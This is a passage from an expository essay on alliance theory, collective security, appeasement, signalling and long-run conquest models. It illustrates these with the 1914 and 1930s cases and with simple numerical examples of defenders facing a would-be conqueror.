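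Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, used this reasoning to repair a gap in Waltz's theory. Waltz had argued that states in a system with several great powers are prone to two opposite mistakes, but his theory gave no way to predict which one they would make. They may pass the buck, as he thought Britain and France did before the Second World War. Or they may *chain-gang*, which means following a reckless ally into war because losing it would endanger them. His example was 1914, when Germany felt bound to follow Austria-Hungary, and Russia to follow France.

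Christensen and Snyder argued that the answer depends on whether leaders think attackers or defenders have the advantage. Before 1914, leaders believed that attack was easy and that an ally could collapse quickly, so they tied themselves to their allies. In the 1930s they believed that defence was strong, so they thought it was safe to let another country fight first. Christensen and Snyder considered both beliefs wrong and traced them to the influence of military organisations and to what leaders had learned from earlier wars.

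Free riding and chain-ganging are therefore hard to prevent at the same time. A treaty that binds B and C to fight whenever A does stops them from leaving the fighting to A. But it also lets A refuse a reasonable compromise, or strike first out of fear, knowing that B and C will have to follow. A limited-aim ally is less dangerous to its partners than Austria-Hungary was because it has no territorial ambitions, but it can still start a war if it is frightened.

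The theory explains the contrast between 1914 and 1939 well, but Waltz had already picked out these two cases as opposites, and several other things had changed between them. The memory of the First World War alone might have made Britain and France slow to fight.

### How people behave in the laboratory

Experimenters have run contests between groups to see whether people free ride as much as the theory predicts. In a typical design, each group member receives some money and decides how much of it to spend on the contest. The group that spends more is more likely to win a prize, and nobody gets back what they spent.

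Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010) compared contests between individuals with contests between groups, and let members punish each other in some of the group contests. In theory, neither competing in groups nor allowing punishment should affect a side's total spending. With linear cost and a prize that every member enjoys in full, a group should spend the same total as one person, for the same reason that ten defenders with linear cost spend no more than one. Punishment should make no difference because a selfish player wouldn't give up money to punish a partner.

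Individual subjects spent more than predicted, groups spent substantially more than individuals, and groups whose members could punish each other spent even more. Any free riding was far too weak to hold spending down to the predicted level.

One reason for such behaviour may be *parochial altruism*, a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group but not for outsiders. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) measured how cooperative their subjects were in a separate game and then observed them in a group conflict. They concluded that parochial altruism motivated the conflict and that their design ruled out competing explanations.

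It is harder to say how much this should reassure the defenders. Individuals with no partners to be loyal to also overspent, so loyalty can't explain all of the groups' extra spending. A real conqueror might overspend as well. In the linear contest above, the ten defenders would have to spend ten times their predicted amount to have an even chance against a conqueror who spent only its predicted amount. Parochial altruism may not extend to other countries either. A soldier may risk his life for his own country without wanting his government to spend money defending someone else's.

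### Punishing those who stay at home

The subjects who could punish each other spent the most, which suggests a remedy. Under *collective security*, every state promises to act against any aggressor, whoever the victim is, and to punish states that fail to help. The hope is that a conqueror with 35 units will expect to face all 65 of its opponents' units and won't attack, so nobody has to pay for a war.

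Niou and Ordeshook (1991), in *Realism Versus Neoliberalism*, found that such a promise can be an equilibrium even when no authority stands above the states, and so can a balance of power. Collective security protects every country, so states can try to become richer without worrying about whether their neighbours are growing faster. Under a balance of power some countries may not be safe, so each has to watch its share of the total. Limited-aim actors should therefore much prefer collective security.

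But Niou and Ordeshook also found that a collective security equilibrium is more fragile. It isn't *strong*, because a group of states may gain by abandoning it together even though no state gains by abandoning it alone. It also isn't necessarily *perfect*, because it may depend on threats that the actors wouldn't want to carry out if the time came. A balance-of-power equilibrium in their game has neither weakness.

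The case of 35 against 25, 20 and 20 shows how a threat can fail this test. The conqueror attacks B, A comes to help, and C stays at home to save 2 units. Under the rule, A and B must now take 5 units from C. If C expects this, it will fight, since it ends with 18 by fighting and 15 by staying at home. But suppose A and B would each lose 1 unit by collecting the fine. They have already won the war and they don't value C's land, so they would rather not collect it. If C can foresee this, the threat of a fine gives it no reason to fight.

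One answer is to punish A and B as well if they let C off, and then to punish anyone who fails to punish them. This can work if the chain never ends. A fines C to avoid being fined itself, and whoever would have to fine A has the same reason to do so. No single actor gains by breaking the rule as long as it expects all the others to keep it. But if nobody expects another war after the one with the conqueror, nobody will punish the last punisher for failing to act. It therefore won't act, and the one before it has no reason to act either. Even in an endless chain, A, B and C could all save themselves trouble by agreeing to drop the punishments.

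If A and B were greedier and wanted C's land, they would gladly collect the fine, which would solve this problem. But they might also accuse C of shirking when it hadn't, and the conqueror would be happy to help them enforce the rule because it would get some of the land.

A and B could instead punish C by refusing to defend it next time. They would lose nothing at first, but if the conqueror then took C, the conqueror would have 55 units against their 45. They would have to rescue C after all, and C knows this. Olson and Zeckhauser saw the same weakness in threats to expel an ally.

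Economic penalties avoid some of these difficulties, because A and B can close their markets to C without fighting it or leaving it to the conqueror. Niou and Ordeshook thought that institutions that help states gain from economic cooperation are critical to making collective security stable. States that profit from such institutions have something to lose by breaking the rules. But states that impose a penalty usually lose some trade too, so someone still has to make them impose it.

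The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, put these ideas into a treaty. Its members agreed to treat a war begun in breach of the treaty as an act of war against them all, and to cut off trade with the aggressor. When Italy invaded Ethiopia, another member, in October 1935, most members imposed economic sanctions but left out oil, which Italy's army needed most. Austria, Hungary and Albania refused to take part in the sanctions, and the other members did nothing to punish them.

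## Can the defenders recognise the danger in time?

In the earlier examples, the defenders know that the actor with 45 units wants everything, but real governments have to guess. A neighbour that demands one province may want only that province, or may want everything else later, and its demand would look the same in both cases.

Suppose A, B and C face such a neighbour. If they fight it together now, they are sure to win but lose 10 of their 55 units. If they wait, they lose all 55 if the neighbour wants everything, and nothing if its aims are limited. Let p be the probability that it wants everything. They then lose 55p on average by waiting, so they should fight if p is above 10/55, or about 18%. If p is 20%, they should fight, even though four out of five such wars would be against a neighbour that was no danger to them.

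Each defender's threshold depends on how they divide the burden of fighting. If each bears a third, A and B want to fight when p is above 17%, but C, which has less to lose, wants to fight only above 22%. At 20%, A and B would go to war but C would refuse, and they can't win without C. If they divide the burden in proportion to their shares of the world, the threshold is 18% for all three. They may still disagree about p, and since the coalition needs every member, it will fight only if even the lowest of their estimates is above 18%.

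### Taking a little at a time

A would-be conqueror can try to keep the defenders' estimate below the threshold by taking only small pieces. This is called *salami tactics*, a term that goes back at least to the late 1940s. According to *Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021), the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by getting them to abandon one part of their own party after another.

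In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American strategist Thomas Schelling compared the method to that of a child told to stay out of the water. The child puts his feet in, then stands up, then starts to wade, and no single step seems different enough from the last to punish.

Schelling's explanation was that nearly every commitment is unclear about what would trigger it. No government starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers stray across its border, so it will tolerate some trespass, and neither side knows exactly how much. An intruder can find out with a small probe. If it meets resistance, it calls the incident an accident and withdraws without embarrassment. Otherwise, it goes further next time and treats the first incident as a precedent.

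Suppose the rival takes one unit of C's land every spring. No single unit is worth a war that costs 10. After five springs each side has 50 units, and after the sixth the defenders can no longer win. They have lost only 6 units, less than the war would have cost, but they now have no way to protect their remaining 49.

Maass lists several conditions that make salami tactics attractive, including damaging retaliation, land that is easy to seize, and a good chance of calming fears about what the aggressor will take next. If the defenders can stop the aggressor only by all acting together, it has to calm only one of them.

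The method sometimes fails. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had misjudged how much the United States would tolerate in Cuba, and that the Korean War may have begun as an attack that its planners hoped was too small to bring an American response. Since a state can't define all its commitments exactly, he suggested that it might benefit from a reputation for occasionally reacting to things it could have ignored. An intruder that can't tell which small advance will start a war has to treat every one as dangerous. A coalition would find it harder to build such a reputation, because if A reacts to a minor intrusion on C's border, B may see no reason to follow.

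### Paying to find out

The defenders may also have their own reasons to make small concessions. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising state's demands are limited. The declining state would rather meet limited demands than fight, but if the demands are unlimited, it would rather fight, and as early as possible, because it is losing strength. Standing firm early improves its chances in a war but raises the risk of an unnecessary one. In equilibrium, it generally makes a series of concessions.

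Game theorists call this kind of bargaining *screening*. A rival that wants little accepts an early offer and stops, while one that wants more makes further demands. Suppose the defenders think there is a 60% chance that the rival wants 3 units of land, a 30% chance that it wants 8, and a 10% chance that it wants everything.

| What the defenders do | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Fight at once | 10 |
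| Concede 3 units, then fight if the rival asks for more | 7 |
| Concede 3 units, then 5 more if the rival asks | 9.7 |

The defenders lose least under the second policy. The first concession will probably satisfy the rival. If the rival asks for more, the chance that it wants everything rises from 10% to 25%, and the defenders still lead by 52 to 48. Conceding another 5 units would let them learn for certain whether it wants everything, but the rival would then lead by 53 to 47.

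Appeasement can therefore be sensible even if it eventually fails. DiMuccio (1998), in *The Study of Appeasement in International Relations*, complained that most journalists and politicians, and even many scholars, ignored serious research on appeasement and relied on the very negative view of it that followed Britain's failure in the late 1930s. Treisman (2004) also thought the usual presumption against appeasement was far too strong, because a state that appeases one challenger can save the strength it needs to deter others.

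The table assumes a rival that wants everything will keep asking for more. A patient one might take its 3 units, then wait until it was strong enough to take the rest.

### What good behaviour can reveal

The defenders can learn something from an actor's restraint only if a would-be conqueror would give up too much by imitating it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

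Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of Kydd's model with two rounds. In each round, two states choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs in the second round:

| What the two states do | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
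| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The first-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by w, which measures how much is at stake in that round. Each state believes the other is benign with probability t. Suppose t is below one half, so that a benign state wouldn't risk cooperating if there were only one round.

If only benign states cooperate in the first round, a hostile state that defects at once expects 2wt and reveals that it is hostile. If it pretends to be benign, it expects w(2t − 1) in the first round and 2t in the second, so it does better by pretending when w is below 2t. A benign state expects w(3t − 1) + 2t if it cooperates and wt if it doesn't, so it cooperates only if w is below 2t/(1 − 2t). Between these two limits, cooperation is a completely reliable sign of good intentions. When t is one third, the first round has to be worth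 between two-thirds and two times as much as the second. When t is one tenth, it has to be worth between 0.2 and 0.25 times as much.

The range narrows as trust falls but never disappears, so Kydd concluded that two benign states can always reassure each other by starting with stakes of the right size. *Offensive realists* disagree. These scholars think that states can hardly ever be confident of each other's intentions and must assume the worst.

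Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them students. Benign players sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were lowest, and nearly 85% when they were highest. Signals were therefore more reliable when the stakes were higher, as Kydd had predicted. But when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Governments may do worse, because they have much more to lose and lack the clear rules of a laboratory game.

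Governments can signal that they are satisfied with what they have by cutting their forces, passing up an easy conquest or joining institutions that restrict them. In the four-actor world, the rival could agree to let A and B build fortresses along its border. Agreeing would make a would-be conqueror's plans harder to carry out, but would take away nothing that a satisfied rival wanted.

A rising conqueror has an unusually strong reason to hide its aims, because it will be able to take more if it waits. *The Uncertainty of Decline*, a study of signals between rising and declining states, suggests a partial remedy. It finds that a declining state can get a hostile rival to reveal its aims by continuing to oppose it in a limited way even while cooperating with it, because the rival then has less to gain by hiding them.

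### A rival that is growing

If the rival grows by 10% a year and the defenders don't grow at all, it passes their 55 units early in the third year. The cost of waiting until then depends on how much luck matters in war. In Polborn and Polborn's formula with α at 8, the stronger side usually wins but can lose:

| Years the defenders wait | Rival's strength | Defenders' strength | Chance that the defenders win |
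|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 55 | 83% |
| 1 | 49.5 | 55 | 70% |
| 2 | 54.5 | 55 | 52% |
| 3 | 59.9 | 55 | 34% |

With these odds, waiting even one year considerably reduces the defenders' chances. If the stronger side always won, they could watch the rival for two years without reducing their chances. If the defenders grew by 5% a year, the rival wouldn't pass them until the fifth year.

A state starts a *preventive war* because it fears having to fight under worse conditions later. *Preventive War and the Balance of Power* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1987) extends the pair's earlier theory to two periods and lets countries grow at different rates. If one country is going to hold more than half of all resources in the second period, the others have a reason to attack it in the first, but Niou and Ordeshook found that war is only one of several possible responses.

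The four-actor world can illustrate this if we treat the three years of growth as the gap between the two periods and again assume that the stronger side always wins. The rival knows the defenders will attack now, with 55 units against its 45, so it does better to give them some land first. If it hands over 2.1 units, it starts with 42.9 and grows to 57.1, the same as the defenders will then have, so they are safe without a war. Without the transfer, the defenders could still match the rival's size after three years by growing about 2.9% a year.

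This settlement works because growth stops after the second period. If the rival kept growing by 10% a year, it would soon have to hand over more land, and the defenders would have to go on threatening war to get it.

Powell gives another reason to fight early, one that applies even if the rival isn't growing. The defenders have to pay every year for the forces needed to deter an attack. Suppose they spend 1 unit a year on these forces for as long as the rival exists, and give each year 5% less weight than the one before. The weighted total is 20 units, twice the cost of the war.

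### When the coalition causes the war

In the example so far, the defenders lose 10 units in a mistaken war, and they could avoid it by waiting. But their preparations may frighten the rival into attacking, because it doesn't know their aims either. The security dilemma therefore also arises between a coalition and the power it fears.

Suppose the rival wants only its own 45 units. It sees A, B and C sign a treaty and start to mobilise. If they attack, it loses everything. If it strikes A before the others are ready, it loses 10 units in the fighting but becomes too strong for them to attack. It should strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 10/45, or about 22%. Its fear is reasonable, since the defenders would attack if they thought the chance that it wanted everything was above 18%.

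In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether states can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack. When attackers have the advantage and all preparations look alike, satisfied states have to arm and may even have to strike first. They can protect themselves without threatening anyone if defenders have the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look different. A coalition that builds fortresses is therefore less likely to provoke a frightened rival than one that builds tanks.

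In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two models of conflict. In the *deterrence model*, an aggressor takes concessions as a sign of weakness, so the defenders should stand firm. In the *spiral model*, each side mistakes the other's fear for ambition, so firmness makes the conflict worse. Either firmness or concessions can be disastrous in the wrong situation, and the defenders may not know which situation they are in.

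The years before 1914 are the usual example of the spiral model. German leaders complained that France, Russia and Britain were encircling them, although the three had come together partly because they feared Germany. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, wanted to fight before Russia finished the army expansion it expected to complete by 1917. Governments in the 1930s remembered that these fears had ended in a world war.

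### Germany from 1933 to 1941

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men, banned it from having an air force and kept its troops out of the Rhineland, the region along its western border. Many people in Britain thought the treaty too harsh, so Hitler's early demands looked like those of a power with limited grievances. He took Germany out of the League of Nations in October 1933 but signed a non-aggression declaration with Poland three months later. In March 1935 he announced that Germany had an air force and would reintroduce conscription.

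Britain, France and Italy condemned this at a conference in Stresa in April. In May, France and Czechoslovakia each signed a mutual assistance pact with the Soviet Union, although the Soviet Union had to help Czechoslovakia only if France did so first. These agreements covered most of the powers that a coalition against Germany would need, but they soon lost much of their value. In June, without consulting France, Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35% as large as Britain's. Italy quarrelled with Britain and France over Ethiopia and moved towards Germany.

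German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936. French generals overestimated the size of the force and said they would need a general mobilisation to expel it. France had a caretaker government and elections approaching, and Britain didn't want to fight over German soldiers on German soil. The step seemed small, but once Germany had fortified its western border, France would find it much harder to help its eastern allies by invading Germany.

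According to the records Powell cites, Hitler told a small group in November 1937 that he would solve Germany's "problem of space" by 1943–45 at the latest, when Germany's relative strength would peak. He said he might act sooner against Austria and Czechoslovakia if a good opportunity arose.

The British government didn't know about this meeting. Neville Chamberlain, prime minister since May 1937, hoped to find out what Germany wanted and reach a settlement. His military advisers warned that Britain couldn't fight Germany, Italy and Japan at once. After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official in the Foreign Office, wrote that Austria and the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia might be only the first step in an expansion eastwards, but he warned against rushing to that conclusion.

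The Sudetenland, in Czechoslovakia, had about three million German speakers and most of the country's border fortifications. At Munich in September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany take it. France had promised to defend Czechoslovakia but didn't want to fight without Britain. The Soviet Union said it would help if France did, and historians disagree about whether it meant this. Neither Czechoslovakia nor the Soviet Union took part in the conference. Poland and Hungary then took pieces of Czechoslovakia for themselves.

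Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008) that British leaders appeased Germany mainly to gain time to rearm. Britain used the year after the Munich agreement to build fighters and radar stations. But Germany was arming too, and it took over the equipment of the well-armed Czechoslovak army without a battle, so the delay may not have favoured Britain overall.

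In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague. Most people there were Czech, so Hitler could no longer claim that he only wanted to unite Germans. Britain responded by promising to defend Poland. In late August, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, told Chamberlain that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

Powell interprets the concessions of the 1930s as screening. In the standard models, uncertainty causes war, and states that knew everything about each other would find a deal. But Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more, because it discovered that Hitler would not accept even the most it would concede.

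Hitler also learned from the concessions, a harm that the table of average losses leaves out. He had seen Britain and France give way over Czechoslovakia and expected them to give way over Poland. Powell doubts that Hitler would have forced a confrontation over Poland in 1939 if he had known that Britain would stand firm, although he would probably have fought Britain later. The historian Gerhard Weinberg thinks Hitler would have attacked Poland anyway.

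Poland needed help from the Soviet Union, the only great power near enough to send it quickly. In April 1939 the Soviet government proposed an alliance with Britain and France, but the talks went slowly. Chamberlain distrusted the Soviets and doubted the strength of their army, and Poland refused to let Soviet troops in because it feared they would never leave.

The Soviet leader Joseph Stalin also had reason to doubt his prospective allies after Munich. Schelling recounts a similar case from ancient Spain. Rome had let the Carthaginian general Hannibal destroy Saguntum, a Roman ally. When Roman envoys later asked the Volciani to join them against Carthage, the Volciani told them to look for allies where nobody had heard of Saguntum.

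On 23 August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact. A secret protocol placed eastern Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Bessarabia, then part of Romania, in the Soviet sphere. Stalin's own aims were not limited, so Hitler could tempt him with other countries' land as well as peace. Britain and France could hardly match this offer, since they were asking him to help defend Poland.

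Hitler had planned to attack Poland on 26 August, but he postponed the attack after Britain and Poland signed a formal alliance and Italy said it wasn't ready for war. He told Hermann Göring, the head of his air force, that he wanted to see whether he could keep Britain out. He attacked on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war two days later. The Soviet Union invaded eastern Poland on 17 September.

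Stalin expected a long war in the west that would wear out both sides, but France fell in June 1940 after six weeks of fighting, while the Soviet Union was still supplying Germany with oil and grain. Hitler again hoped that Britain would give him a free hand in the East. When it refused to negotiate, he ordered an air offensive and preparations for an invasion. Powell points out that by then Hitler no longer doubted that Britain would stand firm, and Germany was attacking it because it was doing so.

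Britain and its empire could hold out but had little prospect of defeating Germany alone. In the spring of 1941 Stalin received many warnings of a German attack and dismissed them, partly because he suspected Britain of trying to draw him into the war. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June. Winston Churchill, who had replaced Chamberlain in 1940 and had opposed communism for decades, promised help that evening. In July the British and Soviet governments agreed to support each other and not to make a separate peace.

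The United States passed neutrality laws in the 1930s but began supplying Britain under the Lend-Lease Act of March 1941. It extended this aid to the Soviet Union that autumn. It entered the war in December, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war on it.

Of the great powers that fought Germany, only Britain and France went to war before Germany had attacked or declared war on them. The coalition's two strongest members, the Soviet Union and the United States, joined after Germany had conquered most of the continent, and did so because their enemies forced them to.

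### What did Hitler want?

Historians have studied captured German records for decades and still disagree about Hitler's aims. In *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), the British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that Hitler, like earlier German statesmen, wanted to make Germany the strongest power in Europe. In Taylor's view, Hitler had no timetable and mostly waited for other governments to create opportunities for him. Taylor thought the 1937 meeting had more to do with German domestic politics than with planning a war, and that the war of 1939 resulted from mistakes on both sides.

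Hugh Trevor-Roper, another British historian, attacked the book the same year. He argued that Hitler had never given up the aim he set out in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s, which was to conquer land in the East. Trevor-Roper and others thought an empire there was Hitler's final goal. In the 1960s, the German historian Andreas Hillgruber argued that Hitler planned to advance in stages, first to control Europe and eventually to compete with the United States for world domination.

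Later historians have paid more attention to timing. Tim Mason argued that strains in the German economy helped push Hitler into war in 1939. Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), emphasised that Germany would fall behind in an arms race with Britain, France and the United States, which gave Hitler a reason to fight early. Most historians now accept that he wanted a war of conquest in the East but improvised many of the steps that led to it.

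In the appeasement models, a rival's aims are fixed but hidden, and concessions can reveal them. This fits Trevor-Roper's account of Hitler fairly well. In Taylor's account, Hitler wanted more as more became available, so concessions helped create the danger that the defenders were trying to measure. A firm stand over the Rhineland or Czechoslovakia might have kept the peace if Taylor was right. On Trevor-Roper's account, it would probably have delayed the war or started it sooner, and the defenders' best hope was to fight while Germany was still weak.

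## Does conquest feed on itself over the long run?

By June 1941 Germany could draw on the farms, factories and railways of most of continental Europe, and each conquest had made the next one easier, but four years later it had lost all that territory. Conquest makes a state stronger, but bad luck, distance and revolt can undo its gains. To find out which effect is stronger over centuries, theorists have studied games in which there is always another war.

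### A world of kingdoms

*The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) models a group of rulers who each start with one kingdom and can attack any kingdom on their border. The winner takes the loser's kingdom and resources, and so has a new set of neighbours. Every ruler wants to control as many resources as possible. The chance of winning depends on the two sides' resources and on the technology of war.

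The technology determines how much a lead in resources is worth. If it is *rich rewarding*, the richer side's chance of winning is greater than its share of the two sides' combined resources. If it is *poor rewarding*, its chance is smaller than that. Polborn and Polborn's formula can represent both cases. A ruler with x units who attacks one with y units ends with an average of

(x + y) · x^α / (x^α + y^α).

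This is more than x whenever x^(α−1) is greater than y^(α−1). The richer side therefore gains from war on average when α is above 1, and the poorer side gains when α is below 1. If the two sides start with 60 and 40 units, the richer side averages about 69 after the war when α is 2, and about 55 when α is 0.5.

The technology also affects whether it is better to fight early or to wait. Suppose three rulers have 10 units each and all border one another. One can attack the other two in turn, or let them fight and then face the winner, who will have 20.

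| What the ruler does | Chance of ending with everything if α = 2 | If α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks one neighbour, then the other | 40% | 29% |
| Waits, then faces the winner | 20% | 41% |

When α is 2, the ruler who stays out of the first war is the worst off, so everyone wants to be in it. When α is 0.5, everyone would rather let the others fight first, and if all three wait, there is no war.

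In the published version of the paper, Dziubiński and colleagues describe incessant fighting in a world of many kingdoms. The eventual winner grows slowly and uncertainly at first, then much faster. For example, suppose there are ten kingdoms with 10 units each, α is 2, and one ruler attacks the other nine in turn while they stay separate. If the ruler keeps winning, its chance of victory rises from 50% in the first war to 80% in the second and 90% in the third. Its chance of winning all nine wars is about 30%, but if it wins the first three, its chance of winning the other six is about 84%.

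A ruler that values every unit equally should take this gamble, because it would hold 30 units on average instead of 10. A ruler with limited aims would refuse it. The defenders' best chance to stop a ruler that would take the gamble is therefore at the beginning, when it looks no more dangerous than anyone else.

An empire can also stop growing because its ruler can't reach any more kingdoms to attack. Dziubiński and colleagues find that an empire's size depends on how well the network of kingdoms is connected.

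### Land, luck and time

The economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica have built a series of models in which conflict between societies never ends for good. In *Intervention and Peace* (Levine and Modica, 2017), two societies compete for a fixed number of units of land in a region without mountains or seas to protect them. At most one unit changes hands each period. A society's strength depends on how much land it has and how much strength it gets from each unit, which reflects things like its ability to tax and conscript. The stronger a society is compared with its rival, the more likely it is to gain the next unit.

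The stronger society can also lose land through bad luck, but this is rare. Levine and Modica write its chance of losing a unit of land as a constant multiplied by ε^r, where ε is a small number and r is the society's *resistance*, which grows with its lead. The weaker society has a resistance of zero, so it can easily lose land.

Suppose there are four units of land, the two societies get equal strength from each unit, and ε is 0.1. A society has a resistance of 1 when it holds three units and 2 when it holds all four. If each holds two, either may gain a third. The one that does is about ten times as likely to gain the last unit as to lose one, so an even split soon leads to *hegemony*, in which one society holds all the land.

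Hegemony lasts much longer. Rebels have about a one in a hundred chance per period of taking the first unit, and they will probably lose it again. The resistances on the way to a complete takeover by the other society are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, so the expected wait is on the order of ε^(−3), or 1,000 periods. If one society got more strength from each unit, and the resistances to overthrowing it totaled 4 instead of 3, its hegemony would occur about ten times as often as its rival's.

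Levine and Modica concluded that a balance of power between two such societies is unstable. They also argued that hegemony has been common in history. By their count in an earlier paper, *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2013), a single state ruled China for about 72% of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE. The figures are 87% for Egypt over 1,617 years and 84% for Persia over 1,201 years.

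These figures probably make hegemony look more common than it was. The count for China starts in the year Qin finished conquering its rivals, and the count for Persia starts with the founding of one empire and ends with the fall of another. Historians also treat these areas as regions partly because a single state managed to unite each of them. The figures are better evidence that hegemonies last a long time than that they usually form.

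### When outsiders step in

Levine and Modica explain the exceptions, Europe and India, mainly by outside intervention. The outsiders they describe can send help into a region but are hard to attack because of the sea, mountains, distance or their own strength. The results depend on how early the outsiders step in.

To see why, suppose two equal societies share 11 units of land, and outsiders can lend 12 units of strength to either. A society is safe from losing land only while its side is more than 1.5 times as strong as the other. The outsiders help a society that has shrunk to a certain size, as long as it still has some land, and withdraw once it recovers.

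| Outsiders help a society that is down to | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | The help is too little, and one society takes everything |
| 2 or 3 units | The weaker society survives, and one unit keeps changing hands |
| 4 units | The border moves back and forth anywhere between 4 and 7 units |
| 5 units | One unit near the middle keeps changing hands |

Levine and Modica call the second and fourth results *hot peace*, because the two sides fight along the border but neither gets far. They call the third *prolonged war*. The outsiders rescue each society while it is still strong enough to counterattack, so the war sweeps back and forth without ending. More help can therefore cause more fighting, up to a point.

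Even hot peace can kill many people if it lasts. The civil war in Sri Lanka, which Levine and Modica classify as hot peace, killed about 20 people per 100,000 each year for 26 years, or about 520 per 100,000 in total. The conflict after the partition of India and Pakistan lasted a year and killed about 250 per 100,000. Outside help protects the weaker side from conquest but may not save lives overall.

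A limited-aim actor surrounded by sea could be one of these outsiders, since it would have reason to fear whoever controlled the whole region. But in the models the region can't strike back at the outsiders, and an actor that wants the whole world wants their land too. If that actor learns to cross the sea, the outsiders become ordinary defenders.

### Who starts the wars?

These models are mainly about who is likely to win a war. *Conflict Initiation Function Shapes the Evolution of Persistent Outcomes in Group Conflict* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Marcos-Prieto, 2024) argues that who starts a war can matter more.

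In the model, any number of groups share a fixed stock of resources. In each period, one of two randomly chosen groups may attack the other. Attacks are rare, and their likelihood depends on what the two groups hold. An attacker, however weak, always has some chance of gaining a unit. A group that holds everything never attacks, since it has nothing to gain.

The long-run result depends on which groups are more inclined to attack:

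| Who is more likely to start a war | What we see nearly all the time |
|---|---|
| The stronger group | One group holds everything |
| The weaker group | All groups hold equal amounts |
| Neither | Any division can occur |

Over the long run, the world spends most of its time in whichever state takes longest to leave. If strong groups start most wars, peace lasts longest under a hegemon, because the hegemon has no reason to attack and everyone else is too weak to want to. If weak groups start most wars, peace lasts longest when all the groups are equal, because none of them is weak compared with the others. As long as nobody is ever certain to win, the odds of victory hardly affect which state the world spends most of its time in, though they can affect how long it takes to reach that state.

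The odds may also influence who attacks. By the calculation above, the richer side gains from war when α is above 1 and the poorer side when it is below 1. But Bilancini and colleagues point out that strong states may attack for other reasons, such as a ruler's desire to stay in power. A weak state may attack because it has little to lose, or because a sea or mountain range protects it from retaliation.

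Every group in this model follows the same rule, so the model doesn't describe a world with one conqueror and many contented states. Computer simulations can give different states different rules. Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka built an early simulation in 1977, in which states on a map of hexagons fought their neighbours and the winners took land. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll developed it further in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990) and compared how well a system of many states lasted under different rules for choosing wars and sharing the losses and gains.

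Lars-Erik Cederman's simulations, in *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997), come closer to the question here because only some of his states are predators. He found that defensive alliances and strong defences, which ought to protect small states, can make it more likely that one state will dominate. When conquest is hard, few predators manage to grow, so one that does may face no rival of its own size.

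### When one side can only lose

Over a long series of wars, limited aims have a disadvantage that doesn't show up in any single war. Levine and Modica note that a society that refuses to fight loses land and never wins any, so a neighbour that does fight will gradually take its land. A limited-aim actor does better because it will fight to recover its own land, but it still can't gain from good luck.

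Suppose a conqueror and a defender each have 5 units of land, and each war moves one unit from the loser to the winner. The defender takes back land it has lost but never takes any of the conqueror's original 5 units. If the defender wins while it still has all 5 of its own units, nothing changes.

| Defender's chance of winning each war | Limited-aim defender | Equally strong defender that wants everything |
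|---|---|---|
| 50% | Loses everything after 30 wars on average | Has a 50% chance of taking everything |
| 80% | Loses everything after about 2,265 wars on average | Has a chance above 99.9% of taking everything |

The limited-aim defender eventually loses in both rows, because a long enough run of bad luck will come sooner or later and no run of good luck can remove the conqueror. But the wait can be very long. With one war every ten years, it is about 300 years in the first row and more than 22,000 in the second. (If captured land also improved the conqueror's odds, the wait would be shorter in both rows.)

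So a coalition that wins most of its wars may be safe for any period its members care about, but one that wins only as often as it loses won't be. A coalition can do better by using a victory to weaken the conqueror permanently, for example by making one of the conqueror's provinces independent. Its members can do this even if none of them wants the province.

### Do the defenders stay limited?

A defender may also change over time. Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, argued that centuries of competition spread the habits of aggressors, even among people who would have preferred peace. His argument starts with a few premises:

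- Several tribes live within reach of one another, with no authority above them.
- If all of them choose peace, all can have it.
- One tribe is ambitious and strong enough to conquer its neighbours.
- No tribe can end the struggle by its own choice, but any one tribe can force it on the rest.

Each threatened tribe then faces one of four outcomes. The aggressor may destroy it and settle its land, or absorb it and make its people serve the new rulers. The tribe may instead flee somewhere remote and leave its land to the aggressor, or defend itself successfully, which Schmookler thought would require it to copy the weapons, organisation or whatever else made the aggressor strong. In all four cases, what he called "the ways of power" spread.

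Schmookler thought a single aggressor was enough to start the process, and he didn't claim that people are naturally violent. Selection then continues the process, much as it can darken a population of moths in a sooty landscape without any moth wanting to be darker. This can be slow, and weak societies may survive beside strong ones for centuries. But he thought fleeing offered only a temporary escape, because better transport and growing populations eventually bring the powerful to the most remote places.

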